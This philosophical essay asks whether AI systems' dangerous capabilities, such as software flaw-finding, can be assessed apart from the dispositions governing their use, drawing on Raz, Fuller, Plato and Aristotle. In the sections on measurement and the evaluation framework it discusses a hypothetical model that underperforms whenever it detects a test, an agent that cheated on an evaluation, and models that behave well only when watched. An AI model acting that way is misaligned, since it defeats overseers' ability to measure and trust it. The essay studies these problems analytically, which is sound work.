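# Can Dangerous Capabilities Be Assessed Apart from the Dispositions That Govern Their Use?

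## Capabilities, dispositions and three ways of separating them

Developers and regulators test AI systems for *dangerous capabilities*, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm if a person or the system itself misused them. Examples include attacking computer networks and manipulating people. Many of these capabilities also have legitimate uses, which raises the question of whether it makes sense to assess what a system can do separately from what the system or its user is inclined to do.

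In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The maintainers used this knowledge to write a repair, but a criminal could have used it to take firewalls offline. Anthropic has an interest in describing its product as powerful, but outsiders have checked some of its findings. By the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), assessors, nearly all of them from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model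 rated as high or critical, and 1,587 were real.

### The terms

A *capacity* is a power to do something. People, institutions and tools all have capacities. *Capabilities* (2024), an attempt at a formal classification, treats ability, competence, skill and capacity as near-synonyms and lists some features they share: a single entity or a group can have them, they can go unused, and they are connected in some way to a goal or interest.

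The working definition of *capability* comes from Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024): a model has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that a language model is an agent. They also mean a standing capability, not success on one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet, but still has the general ability to serve. Similarly, a flaw-finding system still has its capability when it has no code to examine.

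A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act, choose or respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. The stock example is the fragility of a glass. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes David Lewis's formula, which says that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent that stimulus. The paper notes that this has problems as a strict definition, but it is a good guide for assessors because it shows that they have to specify both a stimulus and a response. "The system is well-behaved" specifies neither, so it doesn't ascribe a definite disposition, as "If a stranger asked it to break into a hospital's network, it would decline" does.

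People who evaluate AI systems usually call a system's measurable dispositions *propensities*. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the word for any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, including biases, stylistic habits and alignment with human values. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer it to "alignment" because they consider it more flexible and less loaded.

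Most of a system's dispositions, such as a tendency to write long reports, matter little to how dangerous it is. A *governing disposition*, by contrast, determines whether, when and for what purpose somebody or something uses a capacity. For the flaw-finder, a tendency to tell maintainers about a flaw before telling anyone else would be a governing disposition, as would a tendency to test each break-in on a live network.

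### What "apart" can mean

Someone who proposes to assess a capability apart from dispositions may be claiming any of the following, and the claims are not equally good:

- One can say what the capability is without mentioning a disposition.
- An evaluator can find out how much of it a system has without knowing the system's dispositions.
- One can judge how valuable or dangerous it is without knowing the dispositions that will govern it.

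Two papers appear to support the claim about definition. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within given budgets of work and limits on input. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation down into parts such as the task, the system under test, its inputs and the scoring, and its main framework has no separate place for what the system tends to do.

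One philosophical view complicates the separation of capabilities from dispositions. It holds that having an ability is having a disposition to do something when trying to do it. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) examines this view and finds that it has some of the same problems as its predecessor. If the view is right, however, every capability is a kind of disposition, and no definition of capability could leave dispositions out entirely.

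This need not trouble the assessor much, because one can still define the capability without the dispositions that govern its use, even if one cannot define it without any disposition at all. A tendency to find the flaw when one tries is different from a tendency to try, or to sell what one finds, and only the last two govern use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make the same separation in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, noting that a model may know how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so.

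Some definitions in use don't fully separate capabilities from dispositions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour, which a model has if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline. Suppose a flaw-finding model helps the developer's own staff but refuses to help strangers. If most of the prompts read as though strangers wrote them, its average will be low, and by this definition it will seem to lack the capability. The paper partly addresses this by counting as "latent" any capability that steering or prompting can still bring out. But the formula's result still depends on the model's disposition through the choice of prompts, even though the formula doesn't mention dispositions. Harding and Sharadin include the condition "if it tried" to prevent this dependence.

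Measurement is harder, because an evaluator sees only what a system does, which depends on both what it can do and what it tends to do. Suppose the evaluator hides a hundred flaws in a large program and gives it to three systems, A, B and C, each of which would find ninety if it tried. A and B both find ninety, but A would report them to the maintainers, while B would sell them to the highest bidder. C finds only forty, because it tends to hold back whenever its input looks like a test.

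All three have the same capability, by definition. The evaluator gets the right number for A and B without knowing anything about their tendencies. For C she gets the wrong number, and she can't tell from the number that it is wrong. So whether she can measure the capability apart from dispositions depends on the system's dispositions, which she had hoped not to have to find out.

Real evaluations can also mix capability with disposition, as in the imaginary case of C. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a chapter in a textbook from a French AI safety centre, cites a test of research engineering in which an AI agent cheated instead of solving the task, so the run did not show whether the agent could have solved it. The chapter also gives the example of truthfulness, which requires both accurate knowledge and the honesty to report it. A model that becomes more truthful may only have learned more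 facts.

Value and danger seem to depend almost entirely on disposition. A and B have the same capability and the same correct score, but any maintainer would rather have A look at her code. In an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, sharpness makes a knife a better knife whatever its owner means to cut, and skill at finding flaws looks similar.

Separation can also fail in measurement without failing in judgement. Suppose C's developer published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can then copy and adjust. C's habit of holding back would still spoil the measurement, but it would matter much less to the danger, because some of the people with copies could train the habit away. An assessor who accepts or rejects "separate assessment" as a whole will therefore misjudge some systems.

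Good dispositions alone do not determine the value of a capability either. Anthropic estimated that by 22 May 2026 it had told open-source maintainers about 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the maintainers had repaired 75. The count was early, and Anthropic thought it was probably missing some repairs. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Although everyone involved means well, there is a period when more people know about the flaws than before and most of the flaws are unrepaired.

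### Whose disposition governs

The governing dispositions discussed so far have mostly been the system's own. It is right to focus on these when a system acts with little instruction, because it can then do things that nobody asked for. Without human steering, Mythos Preview found nearly all the flaws that Anthropic described in technical detail and developed many of the related exploits (working methods of attack).

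Often the disposition that matters is the user's. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, but gave access to selected companies and maintainers. On 6 October 2026 it launched an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access, with fewer of the filters that normally block security work. This vetting assesses people and organisations and does not change the model. The relevant capacity may also belong to the user and the model together. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model could not create it alone.

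The disposition may also belong to someone the developer never dealt with, who has stolen a copy of the system or retrained it. The thief gets the capability along with the copy. The developer's vetting of customers no longer protects anyone, and the system's refusals last only until the thief finds a way to remove them. Evidence about capabilities is therefore more durable than evidence about dispositions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) covers a similarly wide range of threats, telling developers to plan for insiders such as staff and contractors, for outsiders from ordinary users to states, and for the model itself as a source of harm.

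Whether a capability is used can also depend on the dispositions of both the user and the system. If a malicious user asks for a break-in and the system refuses, nothing happens unless the user can get around the refusal. In that case, an assessor needs to know both the user's intentions and how the system tends to respond.

### How the tests came to be divided

Shevlane and colleagues, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, also set out much of the present vocabulary in their paper. They were concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations to establish how far a model is capable of causing such harm, and alignment evaluations to establish how far it has the propensity to do so.

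On the capability side, they listed nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (its ability to spread copies of itself). The flaw-finder belongs under cyber-offence, whose description covers both discovering vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

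To connect the two kinds of test, they offered a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". Misuse means that a person directs the capability to a bad end, and misalignment here means that the system applies it harmfully without such direction. The rule still includes a disposition, but it stipulates a bad one so that the assessor doesn't have to discover the real one. CeSIA describes the result as an upper bound on potential risk, which seems right provided that the test has elicited the system's full capabilities.

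The division was convenient, though Shevlane and colleagues did not defend it on those grounds. A capability test can have a clear standard of success, such as whether the system found a flaw. Evaluators can grade such tests by difficulty, repeat them on each new model and watch the scores approach a threshold. Developers' safety frameworks have since made much use of capability thresholds. The same finding is relevant whether the threat is a criminal user, a hostile state or a misaligned system, so evaluators don't have to know in advance which to expect. Before Shevlane and colleagues published their paper, ARC Evals, an evaluation team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation ahead of the models' wider release.

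Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be the most challenging to build, since they must give assurance about behaviour across a wide range of settings. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave well only during the test.

The paper asks for more than capability tests. For any model that the rule of thumb marks as highly dangerous, it calls for very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance of alignment before deployment. Even when the paper was written, the two kinds of test overlapped somewhat. The paper treats a model's goal-directedness as partly a matter of capability (can it pursue a goal effectively?) and partly a matter for alignment tests (is it more goal-directed than its developer intended?).

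More recent work addresses propensities, which had been neglected. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that risk comes from sufficient capabilities and certain propensities together. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities to matter more as lack of capability becomes less of an obstacle to dangerous behaviour. This is plausible because a capability test can identify which system to worry about when only one in ten can break into a bank, but it doesn't help to choose among them when all ten can.

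An assessor of the flaw-finder should first ask whether its skill can serve opposite ends or favours one of them. She can then work out how the skill and the disposition governing it together determine value, and whether more skill is always better, always worse, or better only under some dispositions. Next she measures the capability, allowing for the possibility that the system may not try, and establishes whose disposition will govern it and how much anyone can learn about that disposition. She can then decide whether the capability finding would have been enough on its own.

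## Starting from the claim of neutrality: Raz on instruments

Joseph Raz's "The Rule of Law and its Virtue" (1977), a paper in the philosophy of law, contains a well-known statement of the view that a power is neutral and only its use is good or bad. Raz compared law to the knife mentioned earlier.

Raz used "the rule of law" to mean a set of formal requirements, such as that laws be public, clear, stable, general and not retroactive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* places his essay in a dispute about legal positivism, the view that the law can be identified from facts alone, without moral argument. Positivists faced a problem because they agreed with their opponents that the rule of law is good. If no legal system can exist without some of it, then every legal system, however vicious, seems to have something morally good about it. Raz used the knife analogy to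 block that inference.

### The argument from the knife

The reasoning goes like this:

1. Knives are for cutting, so a good knife is sharp.
2. Sharpness is therefore a virtue of the knife as an instrument, because it makes the knife better at what knives do.
3. People can use a sharp knife for moral and immoral ends alike, and it is an equally good knife either way. The virtue is neutral as to the end.
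4. Law is an instrument too, one that guides conduct by rules. Nobody can follow a secret rule, or a rule that the legislature will pass next year and backdate, so law that meets the requirements of the rule of law guides people better.
5. The rule of law is therefore the virtue of law in the way that sharpness is the virtue of a knife, and a government with wicked aims can have it.

The third step supports the conclusion that a murderer's sharp knife is still a good knife, because the standard for appraising knives ignores what anyone wants to cut. But the neutrality of that standard does not imply that the knife's sharpness makes no moral difference, since a blunt knife might have left the victim alive.

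Atiq, in *Law, the Rule of Law & Goodness-Fixing Kinds*, gives a general principle for such appraisals. Some kinds come with a standard for being a good member, as clocks come with the standard of keeping time. Rocks have no such standard. If a feature makes something a better member of its kind, it does so in every possible situation where the thing still belongs to that kind. On this principle, accuracy makes a clock better as a clock even when someone has wired it to a bomb.

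Extending this to strength, intelligence or a model's skill at finding flaws is an application of Raz's account, not a claim he makes himself. It also requires specifying a role, because a knife comes with a purpose and a person doesn't. Strength makes someone a better furniture mover and a better mugger, but not a better person. A general-purpose AI model is in much the same position. Finding flaws is only one of the things people might want it for, and a model that excels at it could help someone maintain a system or break into one.

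### What an instrument is worth

Calling something a good instrument does not tell us what it is worth. In *The Practice of Value*, his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, Raz (2001) called a thing's value merely instrumental when it comes entirely from the value of what the thing brings about, is likely to bring about, or may be used to bring about. He added that instrumental value depends at least partly on a thing's causal powers, which capability tests are also meant to measure.

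Raz needed the definition only to set instrumental value aside, because his lectures were about intrinsic value, so he simply listed the three sources of value as alternatives. An assessor has to go further, because a system's value can depend on which source is counted. Take the imaginary system B, which would sell every flaw it found to the highest bidder. Both its actual effects and its likely effects are bad, but somebody might retrain it and use its skill to get software repaired. B is therefore worth as much as A, which reports flaws to maintainers, if possible uses count, but far less if likely effects do. Nobody can estimate those likely effects without knowing how B, or whoever controls it, tends to act. The part of the definition about possible uses therefore suits someone who wants to value a capability without looking at dispositions, but it is the least useful part for deciding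 whether to release the system next week.

Raz's examples of merely instrumental value were the means of personal survival, including food, shelter and good health. Health is a condition of the person who has it, so a thing can have merely instrumental value without being a tool separate from its user. In a footnote, however, Raz restricted the point to these things *as* means of survival, and allowed that they might be valuable for other reasons. Similarly, even if intelligence is neutral as a means, understanding something may be worth having whether or not it serves a further purpose.

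Something can also have merely instrumental value without being neutral between good and bad ends. A smoke alarm is worth having only for what it does, but it is hard to think of a bad use for one. Thumbscrews are instruments too, and it is hard to think of a good use for them. To call a capacity neutral, one has to show that it serves both good and bad ends, not just that its value lies in its effects.

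### Autonomy as a contrast

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gave a central place to autonomy, which is roughly shaping one's life through one's own choices. He held that autonomy, unlike sharpness, is valuable only in pursuit of the good, and that wrongdoing is worse when it is autonomous.

This makes autonomy a conditional good, which is different from a neutral one. A murderer's sharp knife is still a good knife. But if Raz is right, one can't say of a swindler who freely chose his trade that he has an excellent thing, autonomy, and happens to be using it badly. His autonomy has no value while he swindles, and his life is worse than that of someone whom others pushed into the same fraud. (Kant had said something similar about talents, which he thought good only under a good will.)

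Raz could hold both views because they answer different questions. The first is how good a system is at finding flaws, which doesn't depend on what anyone will do with them. The second is whether it is good that the system can find flaws. Here the skill may be more like autonomy, and we may need to know what governs its use before we can answer. A developer who establishes the system's skill and then reports it as a benefit has moved from the first question to the second, and Raz's knife example doesn't support that step.

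It doesn't follow that a government may take a conditional good away from everyone who would waste it. In the chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), Raz accepted a version of the harm principle under which the law may coerce people only to prevent harm. He wanted the state to promote worthwhile lives by other means, mainly by maintaining the conditions in which people can choose among a variety of options.

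*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter on his account, concludes that Raz's claims about autonomy and the good are too strong. It objects to his claims that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options don't matter for its value. Both objections have some intuitive pull. Suppose a woman leaves the trade her parents picked for her and starts a business selling worthless horoscopes. The business does nobody any good, but many people would say that she gained something by choosing her own work. And an official who turns down a bribe seems to deserve some credit that an official who was never offered one does not, which suggests that a bad option can matter. If these intuitions are sound, the value of autonomy is less conditional than Raz thought. That would not make autonomy more like sharpness, because it would have some worth of its own even when people use it badly.

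Another idea fits more easily with Raz's view. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall takes up Robert Nozick's suggestion that values may have no single correct ranking, so that the particular way a person combines them in a life is itself valuable. That explains why choosing could matter even when all the options are good. Since the options are good, they meet Raz's condition.

### Is law like a knife?

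Lon Fuller argued before Raz that legality is not morally neutral. He listed eight principles for governing through enacted rules, most of which resemble Raz's requirements. One is that officials should follow the rules they have declared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that coherence has more affinity with goodness than with evil, and that even perverted regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. Positivists often cite American slave law and the law of apartheid South Africa in reply. These examples don't refute Fuller, who claimed only a tendency, and tentatively, but the tendency was little help to the people who lived under those laws.

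Fuller had a better argument, which does not depend on how often wicked regimes behave lawfully. He said that judging someone by an unpublished or retroactive law conveys indifference to her powers of self-determination. Governing her by rules she can read in advance treats her as a responsible agent who can understand and follow them. If that is right, governing by such rules involves some respect for people, whatever the rules are for. A knife has no comparable feature, since a clean cut doesn't show respect for anyone. H. L. A. Hart replied for the positivists in 1965 that compliance with the principles is good only as a means of making lawgiving effective, for moral and immoral purposes alike. This restates the claim of neutrality more than it defends it, because Fuller could agree that compliance makes lawgiving effective and still say that it also shows respect for people.

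Smith makes a more general attack in *Neutrality Isn't Neutral*, arguing that people who deny the moral value of the rule of law inevitably bring in moral values without noticing. The charge is more worrying for law than for knives. Calling sharpness a virtue requires some idea of what knives are for, but that idea is about cutting and needn't be moral. It is much less clear that anyone can say what law is for without taking a moral position.

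Besides using the knife analogy, Raz argued that any legal system must comply with the rule of law to some degree in order to exist, but that this degree is too small to matter morally. He also argued that the rule of law is a "negative" virtue, which only corrects evils that law itself makes possible. Non-positivist critics, including Nigel Simmonds, found these arguments an unsatisfying answer to whether law can exist without the rule of law.

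Raz's claim that the rule of law is a negative virtue also fits badly with his knife analogy. Atiq points out that the quality that makes something good of its kind often makes the associated evils worse, as a knife's sharpness does with stabbings. On Raz's account the rule of law does the opposite, since clear and general rules make it harder for officials to abuse the power that law gives them. Atiq finds it very difficult to think of any other kind of thing whose standard of goodness is explained by the need to limit evils that the thing itself creates. Chairs bring the health risks of sitting still all day, but those risks don't explain why a good chair is comfortable.

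Atiq's interest is in law, but the same point helps in assessing a capability. An assessor can ask whether more of the capability would reduce or increase the harm made possible by the thing that has it. More skill at finding flaws would make any break-in worse, so in this respect the skill is like sharpness. The rule of law is more like a restraint on how officials use their power, so it is closer to a governing disposition than to a capacity. Perhaps law was an odd thing to compare with a knife. If so, Fuller can be right that legality isn't neutral without casting doubt on the neutrality of sharpness.

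### Whether Raz held the view at all

In a 2026 article in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, Jonathan Turner argues that the conventional reading of Raz, on which the rule of law is merely a virtue of efficiency and worth only as much as the ends it serves, is mistaken. Turner admits that the comparison with the knife supports this reading, but he defends a "moral instrumentalist" one, on which the rule of law is unequivocally valuable. Since Raz agreed with Fuller that law must always exhibit the rule of law to some extent, Turner concludes that for Raz law is necessarily morally valuable, because it protects autonomy and dignity.

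The 1977 essay itself gives Turner some support, because Raz connects the predictability of law with treating people as capable of planning their future. That is an odd thing to stress for someone who thinks legality is only a kind of efficiency. But Raz also claims that the necessary minimum of compliance is morally insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that law is always morally valuable. Given this mixed evidence, it would be rash to cite Raz as having settled that even law is neutral. This dispute, too, leaves Raz's account of knives unaffected, because Turner objects only to treating law like a knife.

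### The later essay and the problem of good intentions

Raz returned to the subject in "The Law's Own Virtue", a 2019 essay based on remarks he made on receiving the Tang Prize. *Lost Virtue*, a critical post on the legal blog Double Aspect, sets out the essay's argument. One aim of the rule of law is to avoid arbitrary government, which Raz defined as the use of power with indifference to the proper reasons for using it. Governments may act only in the interests of the governed. Honest mistakes about those interests are part of ordinary politics and don't violate the rule of law. Raz concluded that the virtue of the rule of law is that it tends to ensure that a government acts with the "manifest intention" of serving the interests of the governed.

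This makes a governing disposition part of the standard for judging law. *Lost Virtue* calls it a reversal. Under the earlier view, a self-serving or abusive government could comply with the rule of law, and a well-meaning but incompetent one might fail to. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, welcomes the later work for pointing to a more positive virtue, officials acting for good reasons. But Raz kept part of the earlier account. In a passage Atiq quotes from the later essay, he still described the rule of law as protection against wrongs that law itself makes possible. If Turner is right about the 1977 essay, the change was also smaller than *Lost Virtue* supposes.

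The main objection in *Lost Virtue* is that judging governments by their intentions excuses incompetence. A driver who tells the police he meant to keep to the limit but sometimes forgets to check his speed will still get a ticket, and it is unclear why the same excuse should work for a government. Fuller thought that citizens obey the law and in return the government makes it possible for them to plan their lives. If governments are judged by their intentions, citizens must still obey, but the government only has to mean well.

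The post's main example is Canadian administrative law. It criticizes the Supreme Court for repeatedly changing the rules for how closely courts should review officials' decisions, sometimes without announcing the change, and for often failing to follow the rules it has announced. The post allows that the judges may mean to follow the law and serve Canadians. But people who consult the law still find it confused, and knowing that the judges mean well doesn't help them plan.

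The post also casts doubt on whether "the interests of the governed" is a usable test, because the governed have conflicting interests and a government can present almost any favour to one group as a public benefit. For example, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defended a statute of Charles II that required everyone to be buried in woollen cloth, arguing that it encouraged the nation's staple trade.

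The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks good intentions are enough. Raz could reply that an incompetent government still governs badly, and that he has only moved the complaint from the rule of law to ordinary politics. That is a fair reply about how to classify the fault, but it doesn't help the citizen, who needed to know what the law was. The open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were in a similar position. Intentions still matter, though, because the earlier standard could not distinguish a government that uses clear and stable laws to serve its people from one that uses them to rob them, and most people would want to know which they live under.

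Raz's revision doesn't settle whether strength or intelligence is neutral, because it is about law and depends on features that personal capacities lack. Officials hold power on behalf of other people, so there are proper reasons for using it, and an official who ignores them misuses the office. People don't hold their own strength on behalf of others, and there are no reasons for which they are supposed to be strong, so someone who lifts a crate for her own amusement hasn't ignored any. An AI system may fall between the two, since its developer and users can assign it a purpose, but that purpose belongs to a particular deployment and the skill exists without it. Whether a given capacity can serve opposite ends has to be checked case by case, and Aristotle had already observed that people can misuse strength.

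## Checking whether a capacity can serve opposite ends

The oldest test of whether a capacity is neutral is whether it remains the same capacity when someone uses it for bad ends. A trained boxer who knocks down a stranger to steal his wallet has done wrong, but he may still have boxed well. If the same is true of intelligence or persuasiveness, we can't tell whether someone will do good with either one just by finding that he has a lot of it.

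However, using something "badly" can mean using it for a bad end or failing to use it properly. Barney, in *Gorgias' Defense* (2010), contrasts the driver of a bank robber's getaway car with people who plunge a car into a river or plant vegetables in it. The getaway driver uses the car for what cars do, and may drive superbly. Only his kind of misuse matters for the test, so a surgeon who steals kidneys shows that surgery can serve bad ends, while one whose hand slips does not.

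### Gorgias and the boxing teacher

The test goes back to Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), named after a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, the art of persuasive speaking. Gorgias boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the orator would get it. He adds that people should use rhetoric as they use boxing, wrestling or fighting in armour. If a pupil trains at the wrestling school and then hits his parents, Gorgias says, the city should not banish the trainers, who taught him to fight in self-defence. He calls the pupil wicked, but not the teachers or the art.

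Barney finds two arguments here and thinks both fail. One is an analogy with boxing. Pupils who learn to box hardly ever beat their parents, so a trainer has no reason to expect it, whereas Gorgias evidently expects complaints about rhetoric, since he defends it before anyone has criticized it. The other is that teachers pass on rhetoric to be used justly. But Gorgias describes no steps to ensure this, and he has just told prospective pupils that rhetoric will make the doctor and the trainer their slaves. Barney compares his disclaimer to the fine print on an overpromoted drug. She also recalls the case in Plato's *Republic* of someone who returns borrowed weapons to a friend who has since gone mad. Returning them is wrong even though it gives the friend no new motive to hurt anyone.

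These are good objections to the claim that the teacher is blameless, but they don't affect the claim that the art itself can serve either end, because an orator who talks an assembly into an unjust war may have spoken brilliantly. A capacity can pass the misuse test even when the person who provides it deserves blame for doing so.

Socrates also attacks the claim about the art. He first gets Gorgias to say he will teach justice to any pupil who doesn't already know it. Socrates then argues that someone who has learned justice is just, in the same way that someone who has learned building is a builder, and that a just man never wishes to do wrong. It follows that no trained orator will misuse rhetoric, which contradicts Gorgias's speech about boxing.

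The argument is weak where it moves from learning justice to being just, because people often know what is just and don't do it. Gorgias could also have avoided the refutation by admitting that he teaches only speaking, and his follower Polus complains that only shame kept him from saying so. The argument therefore refutes Gorgias, who wanted both to sell power over other people and to vouch for his customers, but it doesn't show that rhetoric can't serve opposite ends.

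Later writers extended the analogy. Barney quotes Isocrates, another teacher of rhetoric, who wondered why critics of public speaking did not also condemn wealth, strength and courage, since some people use those to do harm. Aristotle used a similar list in the *Rhetoric*. He wrote that an unjust speaker could do great harm, but that the same charge can be brought against all good things except virtue, and above all against the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. These do the greatest good when used rightly and the greatest injury when used wrongly.

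These replies target what Barney calls the "harm criterion", the principle that anything people can use to cause harm is bad. The Roman orator Quintilian ridiculed it by pointing out that food, houses and the sun would then be bad too. So the possibility of misuse does not show that a capacity is bad. Plato drew a different conclusion in other dialogues, where he argued that only wisdom is good and that health, strength and wealth are neither good nor bad in themselves, which would make them conditional goods.

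### Powers that go both ways

In the *Metaphysics* (IntraText translation), Aristotle tried to explain why skills can serve opposite ends. He says that a hot thing can only heat, while medicine can produce both disease and health. He reasons that medicine is a kind of knowledge, and a doctor who knows what health is also knows what it is to lack it.

He then noticed a problem, which a later chapter in the IntraText translation sets out:

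1. A non-rational power has one effect, and it must produce that effect whenever it meets a suitable object. Fire next to dry straw burns it.
2. A rational power is capable of contrary effects.
3. If a rational power also acted automatically, it would produce both contraries at once, so that a doctor who walked up to a patient would cure him and make him ill.
4. That is impossible, so something else must decide, and Aristotle's candidate is desire or will.

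This is probably the earliest argument for what we call a governing disposition. If a skill equally enables a doctor to heal and to harm, the skill alone can't determine which she will do, however much of it she has.

Many scholars read Aristotle as saying that medicine is a single power to bring about either healing or harm. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) rejects this reading, arguing that a doctor using her medical knowledge exercises an understanding of health, and through it an understanding of disease. To change anything in a patient she also needs desire or choice, so her knowledge is only a partial cause of the healing or harm. The paper also explains why Aristotle thought that medicine is concerned with health first. Health is one thing, a correct balance in the body, while the innumerable ways of being out of balance have only the lack of it in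 common, so we have to define disease in terms of health.

On either reading, nobody can teach people to heal without teaching them something about how to harm. Similarly, someone who understands what makes a program secure also understands what would make it insecure. But health comes before disease only in definition, and that order doesn't guarantee how people will use what they know. A doctor who poisons people understands health first and disease second, just as other doctors do.

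A power can also be neutral, able to serve opposite ends, even if it is one-way in Aristotle's sense, because an end usually lies beyond the power's immediate effect. Heat has only one effect, but a person can use it to cook dinner or to burn down a barn.

### Cleverness, wisdom and deliberate mistakes

Some intellectual excellences cannot be misused. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. He thought it deserves praise when the goal is noble but is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom, roughly good judgement about how to live, requires both cleverness and a true view of what is worth aiming at. Aristotle thought that wickedness distorts this view, so he concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

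A fraudster who plans his scheme carefully and gets what he wanted has, in one sense, deliberated correctly. In Aristotle's view, he has shown cleverness but has brought a great evil on himself.

Aristotle's claim is more than a definition, because he holds that a bad person fails to see something. Anybody can make a skill immune to misuse by defining it to include a good end. If "noble lock-picking" means picking locks only to help people, then no burglar is a noble lock-picker, but we have learned nothing about burglars. Aristotle's claim, by contrast, could be false. Some confidence tricksters seem to understand loyalty and kindness very well, and use that understanding to make a living. He might reply that they understand these things only as young people, in his view, understand the first principles of philosophy, using the proper language without conviction. It isn't obvious how to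 settle this.

An assessor can leave the question unsettled as long as she knows whether she has found cleverness or practical wisdom. A test of whether somebody reaches a given goal measures cleverness. If she reports the result as "good judgement", readers may think she has found practical wisdom and so learned something about the person's ends.

Aristotle also distinguished skills from virtues by how we judge deliberate errors. In an art, he wrote, someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly, but with practical wisdom and the virtues the reverse is true. Philippa Foot took this up in "Virtues and Vices" (1978). If a teacher misspells a word on the blackboard to explain the mistake, saying "I did it deliberately" fully rebuts the charge that she spells badly. Saying the same in response to a charge of injustice or cruelty does not rebut it, and usually makes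 matters worse. Foot concluded that a virtue is not a mere capacity, because it has to engage the will.

Foot's point is useful when it is unclear what a failure counts against. The imaginary system C's low score counts against its honesty if it held back on purpose, since its skill is then undamaged, and against its skill if it overlooked the other flaws. But her distinction helps only if we already know whether the error was deliberate.

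### The brave villain

Aristotle excluded virtue from the things people can misuse, but Isocrates had included courage among them. Burglars and assassins often seem brave. If they are, people can misuse at least one virtue, and the distinction between capacities and governing dispositions is less clear than it seemed.

Foot imagined a sordid murder, done for gain, in which the murderer faces real danger. She was willing to say that the murder took courage, but resisted calling it an act of courage. She explained this by comparing courage with poison. A poison may not act as a poison in a particular setting. Likewise, she suggested, courage is a virtue but does not act as one when a murderer uses it for a bad end.

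With this comparison, Foot seems to concede that courage can serve a bad end and remain the same capacity. A poison that does no harm in some mixture is still the same substance, and on her account the murderer's courage is still courage, though he has no right to have the act praised. Foot was addressing a different problem, how courage can be a virtue at all, and her answer may well solve it. But an assessor who finds that somebody stays calm and decisive under threat can't infer what he will use those traits to do.

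In the lecture *Virtue*, Georg Henrik von Wright readily accepted that a burglar can be courageous. He held that a courageous person has learned not to let fear obscure his judgement about what to do. He called courage, temperance and industry "self-regarding" virtues because they are useful to the person who has them. Whether a man's courage is useful to his neighbours depends on his attitude to them. Consideration, helpfulness and honesty are "other-regarding" virtues, and bad ends interfere with having them. A person may have learned to see clearly how his actions affect other people, but we would not call him considerate unless he also cared.

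The misuse test sorts the virtues better than Aristotle's blanket exemption does. Courage and industry can serve bad ends, as strength can, but consideration cannot. Honesty is a harder case than von Wright's list suggests, since an informer who truthfully tells the secret police where somebody is hiding has used his honesty, if that is what it is, for a bad end. A system's persistence and composure should generally probably be counted as capabilities rather than good dispositions, because they make the system better at pursuing whatever goals it has.

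Von Wright did not think even courage was an ability. A skill belongs to an activity, such as playing chess, but there is no activity of "couraging" at which brave people excel. Brave acts also share no outward result, since one person may kill a tiger and another jump into cold water. He also declined to call virtues dispositions, because a disposition in the ordinary sense has a characteristic sign, such as sneezing in someone allergic to horses. Courage has no such sign, and a brave man may rightly decide to retreat. Von Wright therefore called the virtues traits of character.

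Courage is still a disposition in the wider sense that assessors need. But his warning matters because some of the tendencies an assessor most wants to know about won't correspond to any single kind of act. If she counts how often someone attacks the tiger to measure courage, she will overrate reckless people and underrate those with the sense to leave.

### When one end comes more easily

The main problem with the misuse test is that almost everything passes it, since even a disarmed landmine can be used to hold a door open. The test can show that a thing serves both good and bad ends, but it doesn't show how readily the thing serves each. People who call a technology neutral often want listeners to conclude that it serves both equally.

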